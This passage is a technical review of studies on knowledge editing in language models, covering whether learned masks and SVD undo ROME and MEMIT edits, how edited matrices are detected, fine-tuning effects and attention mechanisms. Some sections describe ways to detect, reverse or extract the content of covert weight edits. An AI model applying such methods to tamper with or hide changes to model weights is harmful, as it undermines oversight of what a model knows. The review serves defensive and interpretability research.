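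More than four fifths of the masked weights are outside the high-magnitude group, however that group is defined. Deleting the largest updates and applying the learned mask therefore remove mostly different weights, yet both reverse most edits. So no single set of weights has to be removed to undo an edit. The masked weights can be critical only in the weaker sense that deleting them is one efficient way to undo edits.

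### How large the updates are at the masked positions

Holmov and colleagues also report that the update in GPT-2 XL is ten times smaller at the masked positions than in the whole matrix. They conclude that the mask selects weights for their function rather than for the size of their updates. They don't say which norm they used to measure size, so the table compares their figures with what a random 10% of positions would give under two common definitions.

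| | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole update | 18.47 | 3.91 |
| Update at masked positions | 1.85 | 0.57 |
| Random 10%, if the norm is a sum of absolute values | 1.85 | 0.39 |
| Random 10%, if the norm is the root of summed squares | 5.84 | 1.24 |

If the norm is a sum of absolute values, the factor of ten in GPT-2 XL does not show that the masked updates are small. They cover a tenth of the positions, so they would make up a tenth of the total if they were of average size. In LLaMA-3.2, the masked updates would be 46% larger than average. If the norm is the root of summed squares, the masked updates are small in both models. They account for 1% of the update's total squared size in GPT-2 XL, where a typical one is about a third of the average size for the matrix, and about 2% in LLaMA-3.2.

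Papers on editing compute matrix norms in different ways. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) sums absolute values, and reports that a sequence of ROME edits raised the sum for GPT-2 XL's edited matrix by 317%, compared with 61% for MEMIT. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) take the root of summed squares and divide it by the number of weights.

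The norm here is most likely the undivided root of summed squares, which standard software computes by default. A sum of 18.47 over ten million weights would mean an average change of less than two millionths per weight, which seems far too small to change the model's answer from radium to krypton. The figure of 18.47 is also about the right size for a root of summed squares. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) report averages for the numerator and denominator of ROME's formula that imply a norm of about 8 for an ordinary edit of GPT-2 XL, though they don't define their norm either. Still, the table could contain sums in rescaled units, because 1.85 is almost exactly a tenth of 18.47, as a sum would give.

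### Do the masked weights carry the edit?

Neither definition of the norm much supports the idea that the masked updates account for most of the edit. If the norm is the root of summed squares and C = I, the masked part of the update in GPT-2 XL can supply at most a tenth of the length of the value change. If the norm is a sum, updates of average size at a tenth of the positions would also supply roughly a tenth. ROME's actual C loosens the first limit, and a few very large updates among the masked ones could raise the second figure. Even so, the mask probably leaves most of the update's effect on the value in place, and deleting original weights probably accounts for much of what the mask does.

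The edits that wreck the model are evidence on the other side. Yang and colleagues traced these collapses to an inconsistency in ROME's code, which Gupta and colleagues found independently. The formula should use the averaged key throughout, but in some places the code uses the key for the prompt without random text before it. This usually makes little difference, but when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, the two keys differ so much that the denominator falls from about 9.6 to 0.04 in GPT-2 XL. Dividing by such a small number makes the update roughly 500 times as large as usual.

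The mask largely repaired even the worst collapse that Holmov and colleagues list. If that edit collapsed for the same reason, its update was far too large to be offset by removing some original weights, so the mask must have removed the part of the update that caused most of the damage. This suggests that a small part of an update can have a large effect if it falls in sensitive positions, but it doesn't show that the same is true of ordinary edits, whose updates are much smaller and whose keys look different. Restoring the original values at the masked positions, in ordinary and collapsed edits separately, would settle the question.

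### Editing with the mask in place

Holmov and colleagues also tested whether new edits need the masked weights. They applied the learned mask to the model while ROME made each edit, and ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The fall was similar across relations. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for edits to succeed, and that ROME cannot easily use other weights instead.

They don't name the model, although the rest of their analysis covers only GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. They say the mask was active during editing but don't say whether it stayed active when they measured success. It probably did, since they wanted to see whether an edit could work without those weights.

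The mask acts on the MLP's second matrix, so it doesn't change the key, which comes from the first matrix. It also hardly restricts the search for the value vector, because that search sets the MLP's output directly. But ROME's formula has no term for a mask, in the published derivation or in the code as Gupta and colleagues describe it. ROME therefore writes part of the update to masked positions, where that part has no effect.

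The result depends on how ROME measures the gap between the target value vector and the one the matrix currently retrieves. If it uses the unmasked matrix, the outcome is nearly the same as editing first and masking afterwards, because both give the same weights at the unmasked positions and zeros elsewhere. The blocking test would then mostly repeat the reversal test, and its success rate should be about 18% on GPT-2 XL and 21% on LLaMA-3.2, the shares of held-out edits that the mask fails to reverse.

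The actual figure of 38% is higher, so ROME may have compensated for some of the missing weights. This would happen if ROME measured the gap using the masked matrix, because its update would then also make up for the original weights that the mask removed. The edit would lose only the part of the update at masked positions, and a fall of 60 points from that loss alone would be good evidence that this part matters far more than its size suggests. Holmov and colleagues don't say whether ROME used the masked matrix, so the test could be either a near repeat of the reversal result or an important addition to it.

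### Could an edit avoid the masked weights?

A formula that took the mask into account could avoid them. In the worked example with two rows and three columns, the key for Marie Curie is (2, 1, 0), and the edit has to raise the first output entry by 3. ROME does this by adding 1.2 to the first weight in row 1 and 0.6 to the second. If a mask holds the first weight at zero, it also removes the 0.6 that the original weight of 0.3 contributed, so the edit has to supply 3.6. Adding 3.6 to the second weight produces the same first output entry as an ordinary edit.

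The disadvantage of avoiding the mask is that the edit affects other facts more. The key for France is (0, 2, 1), so the ordinary Curie edit shifts the first output entry for France by 1.2, while the edit that avoids the mask shifts it by 7.2.

The same approach works in a full-sized matrix. As long as every row keeps at least one weight whose key entry isn't zero, some update to the unmasked weights produces exactly ROME's target vector. With C = I, a row in which the masked columns hold 10% of the key's squared length needs updates about 11% larger in its remaining positions. Dimension 214 loses about three quarters of its weights and would typically need updates about four times as large. Most rows in the GPT-2 XL mask are much closer to the 10% case, so the extra damage to other facts might be tolerable. The edited layer can therefore produce the new object without the masked weights,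 although ROME's standard formula may not work without them.

The test blocked positions in the one matrix that ROME writes to, but an edit could also go into another matrix. Hase and colleagues found that ROME works at almost every layer of GPT-J, so an editing method that could write to other layers would probably avoid the mask easily.

The 38% of edits that still succeeded are also evidence that the masked weights are not strictly necessary for new edits. Some of these may not be real successes, though, because even an unedited model assigns the new object a higher probability than the original on some prompts.

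### A random mask of equal size

Holmov and colleagues don't report how much ROME's success falls when a random mask deletes the same share of weights. Bayazit and colleagues used this control when they removed facts from GPT-2 and found that their learned masks had a much larger effect than random deletion. The control matters here because pruning tends to weaken edits even when nobody chooses the weights for that purpose.

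In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) combined editing in Llama 3 8B with two standard pruning methods designed to shrink a model while preserving its general abilities. They edited facts in batches of 50, using MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and pruned 25% to 75% of the weights. Editing success fell steadily as they pruned more weights. A drop in editing success after deleting weights is therefore not enough to show that edits depend on those weights in particular.

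Edits generally survived better when Kolbeinsson and colleagues pruned the model before editing than when they pruned it afterwards, so editing methods can apparently adapt to some missing weights. The success rate was also higher in the blocking test than after ordinary masking, which fits this pattern. The comparison is loose, though, because Kolbeinsson and colleagues pruned again after editing, and the second round could remove different weights. Their lowest level of pruning was also well above 10% of a single matrix.

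A random mask of that size would probably do ROME little harm, since it removes so little of the value change. That result would confirm that the learned mask deletes unusually important positions. Showing that edits need those positions requires an editor that can adapt to losing them, such as a version of ROME whose formula includes the mask, or gradient descent on only the unmasked weights. If such an editor also failed on most facts, or succeeded only by badly damaging others, the evidence that edits need those positions would be much stronger.

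## Reading and undoing edits from the edited matrix alone

To undo an edit, Youssef and colleagues remove whole directions from the edited matrix rather than deleting weights at fixed positions. They calculate these directions from that matrix alone, without any training. They assume that the defender has the edited model but not the original weights, the editing prompt or a list of possibly edited facts. Because the method works out what to remove separately for each edit, it could succeed even if no two edits shared any positions.

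### Splitting a matrix into components

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, called components:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component has an input direction v, an output direction u and a size σ, its singular value. When the matrix multiplies a key, each component measures how far the key points along v, multiplies the result by σ and adds that amount of u to the output. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the largest component comes first. The matrix that ROME edits in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 components.

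A ROME update is a single component, with the adjusted key as its input direction and the value change as its output direction. Whether dropping the largest component of the edited matrix undoes the edit depends on the update's size. Suppose the original matrix has components of sizes 3, 2 and 1, and the update is at right angles to all of them. If the update has size 10, the edited matrix has components of sizes 10, 3, 2 and 1, and dropping the largest restores the original matrix exactly. If the update has size 2.5, the largest component is the original one of size 3, so dropping it removes part of the original matrix and leaves the edit in place. Dropping the two largest removes the edit along with that part of the original. In a real matrix the update isn't at right angles to everything else, so the edit can be spread across several components.

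Youssef and colleagues drop the k largest components. They expected the edit to be among the largest because an edit has to make the new object very prominent.

### Dropping the largest components

They tested this on 310 ROME edits from 31 CounterFact relations in each model, with k up to 15. In the table, similarity measures how closely the direction of the update matches that of the largest component (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Reversal is the percentage top-1 overlap with the unedited model. The last column gives the KL divergence from the unedited model, before reversal and after dropping 15 components.

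| Model | Similarity | Reversal, k = 1 | Best reversal | New object remains | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.98 | 87.1 | 94.5 (k = 11) | 1.3 | 6.04 → 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 0.77 | 32.3 | 80.0 (k = 14) | 2.3 | 11.57 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 5.5 | 80.0 (k = 15) | 6.5 | 10.07 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | – | 31.9 | 62.9 (k = 13) | 26.1 | 8.99 → 1.53 |

In GPT-2 XL, the largest component of the edited matrix points in almost the same direction as the edit, and removing it is usually enough to undo the edit. This fits the results of Holmov and colleagues, who report update norms nearly five times as large in GPT-2 XL as in LLaMA-3.2. If those are Frobenius norms, each one equals the update's only nonzero singular value, because a ROME update has rank one.

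In Llama 3, reversal rises gradually as more components are dropped, from 5% with one to 28% with two, 45% with three and 61% with four. Youssef and colleagues conclude that several components together encode the edit. But each edit could instead be mostly in one component, which is the second largest for some edits and the fourth largest for others. The similarities vary enough between edits to allow this, with a mean of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.35 for the second component.

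The best result on GPT-2 XL is well above the learned mask's 77% top-1 overlap on held-out edits, while the two methods are about level on Qwen2.5. The comparison is rough because the facts come from different samples and Youssef and colleagues chose the best k using the same edits they report results on. That choice matters little for GPT-2 XL, where every k from 3 to 15 reverses at least 90% of edits. In Qwen2.5, most failures leave the edit in place, whereas in Llama 3 the model more often outputs neither the new object nor its original top prediction.

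Dropping large components could easily harm the model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports that disturbing a matrix along its dominant directions damages general ability much more than disturbing it along weaker ones. Still, removing fifteen components from one layer seems to do little further harm, since reversed Llama 3 models did about as well as the edited models on six standard language tasks, including grammar, paraphrase and sentiment. Youssef and colleagues don't compare either group with the unedited model in this test, so they could have missed damage common to both.

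### A common form without common positions

ROME's formula makes every update a single component. In GPT-2 XL, this component is usually larger than nearly everything else in the matrix, though the formula doesn't guarantee that. The edits are therefore more alike in form than the formula requires, and a defender can exploit this similarity without knowing an edit's content.

SVD can work even if edits don't share positions, because it is recomputed for each edit, whereas a shared mask must work with the same positions for every edit. The success of SVD is therefore evidence that edits share a form, but it doesn't show whether they also share positions.

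Youssef and colleagues compare each edit's dropped component with the update from the same edit, but not with the dropped components of other edits. The second comparison would be useful because if the components all pointed in nearly the same direction, a defender could remove that direction from any edited matrix, and the edits would have much more in common than their form.

Like the masks, the method brings back old answers by deletion alone, which supports the view that edits hide old knowledge.

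### Edits that aren't in the largest components

Results differ for other editing methods. Youssef and colleagues applied SVD to every matrix that each method edits, using larger values of k where that helped. In the sequential tests, they edited 1,000 facts in batches of 100. The table gives the best reversal percentage, with k in brackets.

| Method and model | Single edits | 1,000 edits together | 1,000 in sequence |
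|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81 (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59 (105) | 59 (125) |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55 (33) | 47 (1,065) | 49 (565) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75 (54) | 67 (490) | – |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81 (475) | 81 (550) | 81 (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64 (2,162) | 63 (1,065) | 62 (1,165) |
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 74 (1) | – | – |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71 (1) | – | – |

MEND is one of the meta-learned editors that Holmov and colleagues left out. It doesn't use ROME's formula, yet dropping one component from each edited matrix removes the new object almost every time, so ROME is not the only editor that produces a dominant component. In GPT-2 XL, reversal falls from 74% with one component dropped to 56% with two and 20% with three, presumably because the later components belonged to the original matrix and removing them damaged the model.

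AlphaEdit edits have no dominant component. Reversing a single AlphaEdit edit in GPT-2 XL requires removing 475 of the 1,600 components in each edited matrix, and in Llama 3 it requires removing more than half. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit confining its changes to directions that stored facts don't use, which makes each edit less prominent. Removing so much of the matrix hardly isolates the edit.

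Surprisingly, Llama 3 still returns to its original top prediction 64% of the time after losing the larger half of several matrices. However, some of these matches are only on words like "the", and top-1 overlap has the same weakness in the mask experiments.

In these results, the common form fits ROME and MEND edits well in the GPT models but doesn't fit AlphaEdit edits, even though AlphaEdit changes the same kind of matrix and produces the same kind of answer. However, Baser and colleagues found that learned masks reverse AlphaEdit edits, so those masks can't depend on a dominant component.

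### Reading the new object with EditScope

Youssef and colleagues also wanted to find out what an edit says. Their method, EditScope, trains the model to name the new object when the edited matrix is the only thing that differs between examples:

1. Create five new tokens with random vectors, and use them as the input every time.
2. Put one edited matrix into the model.
3. Train the weights of a single layer, leaving the edited matrix alone, so that the model outputs the object which that edit installed.
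4. Repeat with the next edited matrix.

The training set had 600 ROME matrices from 20 relations. The test set had 300 other matrices from the same relations and 330 from 11 unseen relations. The table gives the percentage of new objects that EditScope identified correctly when the layer containing the edited matrix was trained.

| Model | Known relations | Unseen relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 99.7 |
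| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.5 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 87.5 |

Since the input never mentions Curie or discovery, "krypton" can only come from the edited matrix. Each update must therefore carry content specific to its fact, beyond any change common to all edits. Holmov and colleagues accept this, since they claim that edits share a subset of critical weights in addition to making fact-specific changes.

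EditScope's success also suggests that edits have something in common on the input side. Nothing before the edited matrix changes from one edit to the next, so every edited matrix receives the same five keys. Under ROME's formula, a key k triggers an update in proportion to (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, where k* is the key of the edited subject. The same five keys trigger almost every edit, perhaps because the adjusted keys C⁻¹k* of different subjects share a direction. They may not, since any of the five keys could trigger a given edit. A shared direction would be compatible with Hu and colleagues' finding that most facts barely interfere with one another, because a trained key needn't resemble the key of any real subject. It would mean shared positions only if its largest entries were concentrated in a few columns.

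In a simpler test, Youssef and colleagues found that edits of the same relation resemble one another. They compressed each edited matrix to 50 numbers and trained a linear classifier to predict which of 30 relations the edit belonged to. The classifier was right for 65% of GPT-2 XL edits, 57% of GPT-J edits and 27% of Llama 3 edits, compared with about 4% for the baseline. Some of what edits share may therefore be specific to a relation rather than common to all edits.

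EditScope fails on AlphaEdit, naming fewer than 3% of the new objects in both GPT-2 XL and Llama 3. The information about the fact is still in the update, however. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, recover the edited subjects by subtracting the original matrix from the edited one. For a ROME edit, multiplying the update by C cancels the adjustment to the key:

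ΔC = Λk*ᵀ

Every row of the result is a multiple of the subject's key, so an attacker can run the model on a list of candidate names and check whose keys fit. For a batch of N facts, the update generally has N components, and the edited subjects' keys fit the space they span. With batches of 10 to 100 facts, the attack identified 93% to 100% of the subjects on average, for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, in GPT-J, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. It requires the original weights and a candidate list that includes the right names, so it is less useful to a defender than EditScope. But it confirms that edits in one batch leave distinguishable traces, even when no single trace dominates the matrix.

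### Telling edited matrices from unedited ones

Earlier detectors examined how a model processes particular facts, so someone had to supply the facts to check. The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), for example, use hidden states and output probabilities, and detect edits reliably even with little training data. Youssef and colleagues instead look for signs of editing that can be detected without knowing the fact.

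One sign of an edit is how much the output changes as the matrix's largest components are removed. In one test, models generated five tokens after each of 100 Wikipedia passages as k, the number of components removed, went from 0 to 15. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84. An edited matrix appears to be more sensitive to losing its largest components, even on text unrelated to the edit. The averages don't show how often a detector based on them would raise a false alarm.

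Another sign of an edit is increased similarity among the vectors that the hidden units write to the residual stream. In an unedited GPT-2 XL matrix, the average cosine similarity between these vectors is about 0.0001. ROME edits raise it to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation, which makes the edited layer easy to spot. The similarity rises in the GPT models because over 80% of the changes to these vectors point the same way. In Llama 3, the changes split about evenly between two opposite directions and largely cancel, so a defender who relied on this sign would miss ROME edits.

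### Does fine-tuning remove an edit?

If an edit depends mainly on one matrix, further training of that matrix's layer should damage the edit more than training other layers. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this by making ROME edits in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuning five neighbouring layers at a time on unrelated data. Fine-tuning erased the most edits when the five layers were centred on layer 10, but its effect on facts from pretraining was about the same whichever layers were trained. This suggests that an edit is more concentrated than ordinary knowledge, although the experiment used only 50 edited facts.

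Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, found a less consistent pattern across 254 combinations of models, editing methods and training settings. They studied MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, but not ROME. The table gives the percentage success rate of AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2. The unedited model scores 20%.

| Layers fine-tuned | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
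| None | 96 | 100 |
| All | 98 | 91 |
| Edited layers only | 66 | 58 |
| Other layers only | 72 | 60 |

They had expected edits to survive if the edited layers stayed fixed, but training the other layers did almost as much damage. An edit evidently also depends on the layers that carry its signal to the output. Oddly, training every layer did the least harm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers forces each of them to change more. If so, the table mixes the effect of which layers were trained with the effect of how much each layer changed. Wen and Zhang's comparison is less affected by this problem because they always trained five layers.

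The editing method can matter even more than the layer. After 1,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning the whole model left MEMIT's success rate at about 93% but reduced AlphaEdit's from 100% to 22%, about what an unedited model scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to AlphaEdit writing to directions the model hardly uses, which training can overwrite without any penalty. This fits the SVD results. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) cites a finding by Staats, Thamm and Rosenow that fine-tuning mainly changes components with small singular values, and AlphaEdit edits don't show up among the few largest. The explanation is incomplete, because full fine-tuning of Llama 2 removed many edits made with either method.

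When fine-tuning removes an edit, the original fact doesn't always return. Cheng and colleagues edited a model to change its answer for where Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the answer was London. The removal of an edit by fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the old fact was still in the model, and it can't replace a test of whether the original answer returns.

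## What edits do to attention in later layers

Holmov and colleagues argue that edits override the original fact in the later attention layers. If an edit changes Curie's discovery from radium to krypton, these layers carry information about krypton from "Curie" to "discovered". According to the paper, the edited matrix writes such a strong signal that the layers pass on far too much of it, and the model predicts krypton instead of radium. Holmov and colleagues call this overattention and claim that it is the mechanism behind all ROME and MEMIT edits.

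### Reading a token's score from the residual stream

Their evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final residual stream vector by a fixed vector for that token. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers have added, so the score is a sum as well:

score(krypton) = u · (starting vector) + u · (attention output, layer 1) + u · (MLP output, layer 1) + …

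Here u is the fixed vector for krypton, and each term is one component's contribution. The model rescales the residual stream just before this step, so the terms add up exactly only if researchers hold the scale fixed. The terms also include only direct contributions. If an MLP's output favours krypton only after a later layer converts it, that effect is counted in the later layer's term.

An attention head's contribution can grow a lot even if its attention weights stay the same. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head gives every token so far a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds up information from those tokens in these proportions. Suppose a head at "discovered" gives "Curie" a weight of 0.2, and the information there would add 1 to krypton's score at full weight. The contribution is 0.2. If an edit changes the information at "Curie"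 so that it would add 20 at full weight, the contribution rises to 4, although the weight is still 0.2. If the edit instead raises the weight to 0.8 and leaves the information unchanged, the contribution rises only to 0.8.

"Overattention" could mean that attention passes on a strong signal in the normal way, or that the edit changes where the model attends. Holmov and colleagues suggest the second when they write that edits "hijack" attention. However, they report contributions to scores but no attention weights, so their measurements don't distinguish between the two.

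### Spikes after the edited layer

Holmov and colleagues averaged the contributions over 1,000 samples. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP contributes 4.55 to the new object's score after a ROME edit, compared with a baseline of 0.13, and attention contributions jump in the following layers. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer contributes only modestly more than before, and attention contributions spike much later, in layers 19 to 21. In both models, MLP contributions after the edited layer follow broadly similar paths for the original and new objects. MEMIT changes each edited layer's contribution less, but again produces a large rise in attention contributions in later layers.

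The mask removes most of this effect. In GPT-2 XL, the spike at the edited MLP disappears and attention contributions in later layers fall substantially. In LLaMA-3.2, the attention spikes disappear, along with an MLP spike in layers 20 to 22.

Some rise was inevitable. In GPT-2 XL, the original object's average probability was 4.5% before the edit, and the new object's was 87% after it. Going from 4.5% to 87% takes a rise of about 5 in score relative to all other tokens, which some part of the model has to supply. A fairer baseline would be ordinary facts that the unedited model predicts with 87% confidence. If attention contributes just as much to those, the spikes indicate a confident answer rather than an edit.

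Holmov and colleagues also don't say at which token they measured the contributions. A direct contribution of 4.55 at "discovered" would need explaining, because the edited matrix doesn't receive Curie's key there. The contribution would make sense at "Curie", but attention outputs at that token don't carry krypton to the end of the prompt.

### Cause or consequence?

Holmov and colleagues treat the disappearance of the spikes as direct evidence that overattention is the mechanism and not a side effect. But the mask changes the edited matrix, which comes before all the attention layers in question. Weakening the signal there would shrink everything downstream, whether or not attention does anything unusual. They conclude that the late MLP spike in LLaMA-3.2 is a consequence of the attention spikes because it disappears together with them. By the same argument, the attention spikes could be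 a consequence of the signal from the edited MLP.

Separating the two requires changing attention while leaving the edited matrix in place. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, though to explain the side effects of edits rather than their success. They used ROME to edit 1,683 facts in GPT-J, one at a time, and tested two kinds of prompt that mention the edited subject. The first asks about an unrelated property. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". The second follows a test by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues and puts the edited statement before a question about a neighbouring subject, such as the Louvre.

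After the edit, the model ranks the correct answer above the new object on 11.9% of the unrelated-property prompts, down from 79.7%, and on 30.4% of the neighbour prompts, down from 62.0%.

Wang and colleagues measured attention weights, which Holmov and colleagues did not. The more an edit shifted the weights at the last token, the higher the probability of the wrongly inserted object, with correlations of 0.62 for unrelated properties and 0.49 for neighbours. The size of the edited vector predicted these errors less well (0.31 and 0.01). This suggests that, at least for side effects, where the model attends matters as well as the strength of the signal.

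They then ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. In the best cases, the correct answer's probability rose by 28.6% on one task and 739.2% on the other, relative to low starting values. The inserted object's probability fell by 54.0% and 89.6%, respectively. Excessive attention weights therefore cause many of the side effects. The experiment leaves out the edit's own prompt, so it doesn't show that these weights also cause the edit to succeed.

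### Edits that succeed with restrained attention

A second experiment comes closer to testing that. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to ROME's search for the value vector. The penalty applies to any head that attends to the subject's last token more strongly than any head in the same layer does in the unedited model, and it pulls all of that head's attention weights back towards their original values. The table shows ROME's scores in per cent without and with the penalty, with the unedited model's score in brackets.

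| Model | Success | Paraphrase | Unrelated properties | Neighbours after the edited statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.9 → 99.8 | 99.6 → 96.4 | 11.9 → 27.8 (79.7) | 30.4 → 49.4 (62.0) |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.9 → 99.8 | 99.5 → 96.9 | 29.4 → 47.7 (92.7) | 52.2 → 58.5 (64.3) |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 99.9 → 99.8 | 98.8 → 96.1 | 15.1 → 34.9 (83.8) | 8.8 → 35.0 (58.3) |

If edits worked by drawing excessive attention to the subject, restraining that attention should make them fail. When a penalty discourages it, side effects shrink but edit success hardly changes. This is the best available evidence against interpreting overattention as a matter of attention weights. It isn't conclusive, because the penalty doesn't eliminate excess attention, and what remains could be enough for the edits to work. The success score is also so close to its maximum that the new object's probability could fall considerably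 without affecting it. The small drop on paraphrases may be a sign of such a fall.

The result is consistent with the weaker reading, in which attention passes on a strong signal in the normal way. Even with the penalty, the search can find a value vector that carries more information in favour of krypton through heads that attend to "Curie" as they did before the edit. But that reading attributes the unusual behaviour to the edited MLP rather than to attention.

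### The same route without edited weights

If attention only delivers the new answer, other ways of changing a model's answer should use it too. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. In-context editing puts the new fact into the prompt, here with 16 worked examples, and changes no weights. For each method, they took about 50 successful and 50 failed edits of facts that the unedited model answered correctly. They measured how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs changed the log-probability of the new and original objects at the last token.

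The results were similar for all four methods. Attention in the middle and later layers accounted for most of the rise for the new object. MLPs added little in GPT-2 XL and somewhat more in LLaMA2.

In-context editing is the most informative of the four methods because it changes no weights. If it shows the same rise in later attention as ROME, that rise can't be evidence that edits depend on common positions in a matrix. At most, it suggests that both methods act through later attention. Even that evidence is limited, because ROME's edits act at the subject and their effect has to pass through attention, while in-context editing puts the new object in the prompt, where attention can copy it. The results are also averages over whole layers, so two methods could use different heads and still look alike.

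Cao and colleagues also learned a transformation that turns the model's activations for the original answer into activations for the new one, and applied it while the model ran. It installed the new object in 98% of 120 edits when applied to attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, but in 3% when applied to MLP outputs in the same layers and 1% when applied to attention outputs in layers 0 to 16. Changing the output of later attention layers is therefore enough to change the answer, without changing any weight matrix. This doesn't show that attention behaves abnormally after a ROME edit, since a normal head given a different vector at "Curie" would also produce a different output.

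### Do MLPs suppress the original object?

Cao and colleagues also found that attention and MLPs in the middle layers both lower the original object's log-probability. This fits less well with the account of Holmov and colleagues, in which later MLPs keep processing the original fact while attention outweighs it.

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of measure. Probabilities add up to 1, so anything that raises krypton's probability lowers radium's. Suppose radium has a probability of 20%, krypton 10% and all other tokens together 70%. An attention output that adds 3 to krypton's score and nothing to radium's raises krypton to 69% and cuts radium to 7%. This attention layer suppresses radium when measured in log-probabilities, but has no effect on it in the raw scores that Holmov and colleagues use.

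This explanation works for attention, which strongly promotes the new object, but less well for the MLPs in GPT-2 XL, which barely promote it. The MLPs may be promoting other tokens, or they may support radium less than before the edit. In the second case, the edit has disrupted the retrieval of the old fact as well as outweighing it. Making both kinds of measurement on the same edits would settle this.

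### Edits that revert when the prompt names the old answer

If the original fact survives an edit, the right prompt might bring it back without any change to the model. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* by placing one of three texts before the usual prompt: a Wikipedia summary of the original object, the original object repeated, or a question that contains the original fact, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The table gives the percentage of cases in which an edited Llama 3 8B returned to the original object.

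| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55 | 62 | 38 |
| MEMIT | 53 | 40 | 37 |
| AlphaEdit | 73 | 68 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning | 49 | 31 | 29 |
| MEND | 35 | 34 | 34 |

These figures overstate how often a typical edit would revert, because Xie and colleagues built the test by editing models with ROME and keeping only the prompts that brought back the original answer. AlphaEdit's high rates are striking because the researchers didn't use it to select the prompts.

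The researchers traced the reversal to attention heads near the end of the network. They used the logit lens to find the heads whose outputs favoured the original object, then switched those heads off. With ROME on Llama 3, the original object's probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new object's rose from 16% to 21%. Across three models and two editing methods, the original object's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points and the new object's rose by 3 to 14. On average, the original object was still more likely than the new one, so these heads account for only part of the reversal.

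Attention in the later layers of an edited model can evidently carry the old answer as well as the new one. But all three texts are about the original object and will usually name it, so a head that copies "Joe Biden" from the prompt would produce the same result even in a model that had lost the fact entirely. A text naming someone who is neither the old answer nor the new one would show how much of the reversal is copying.

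Evidence from the subject's last token also points towards copying. In roughly layers 5 to 15, the added text weakened the new object at that token. But the original object still ranked below the new one throughout the earlier layers, even in prompts where the model went on to give the original answer. The old fact didn't visibly build up at this token, where the unedited model would assemble it.

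### Suppressed or overwritten?

In one sense, ROME overwrites by design, because the edited matrix no longer returns the old value for Curie's key, although the new value may still contain much of the old one. Holmov and colleagues claim that the model as a whole still encodes the original fact, but that overattention keeps it from appearing in the output.

There is good evidence that the original fact remains in the model after an edit, since masks, SVD and the learned prefix of Baser and colleagues all bring back old answers without supplying them.

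There is less evidence that the edited model still retrieves the original fact during an ordinary run and that attention then outweighs it. That idea rests on the MLPs' similar contributions to the two objects, but if later MLPs add about as much to the score of krypton, the new object, as to that of radium, the original, they don't favour the original fact. They may raise the score of any chemical element because the prompt calls for one. The MEMIT results for GPT-2 XL fit this explanation. The edited layers contribute more to both the new object and the original one than the unedited layers contributed to the original, so the edit isn't suppressing the original object at those layers. Measuring the contributions to a third element, such as argon, would show whether the MLPs add anything specific to radium.

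Wang and colleagues suggest that edits may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. In their experiments, restraining attention brought performance on neighbour prompts most of the way back to normal in GPT-J and Llama 3, but performance on unrelated properties of the edited subject recovered much less. Their explanation would make sense, because ROME replaces the value for that subject, and the old value may have carried many of its properties.

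### Why edits don't spread to related facts

Holmov and colleagues also offer suppression as the reason why edits fail to spread to related facts.

The standard test is RippleEdits, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. It asks about facts that should change after an edit and others that shouldn't. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, then:

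- The new sibling should have Prince as a sibling too (logical generalization).
- "The profession of the sibling of Prince" should lead to the new sibling's profession (compositionality I).
- "The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records" should include the new sibling, since Prince founded the label (compositionality II).
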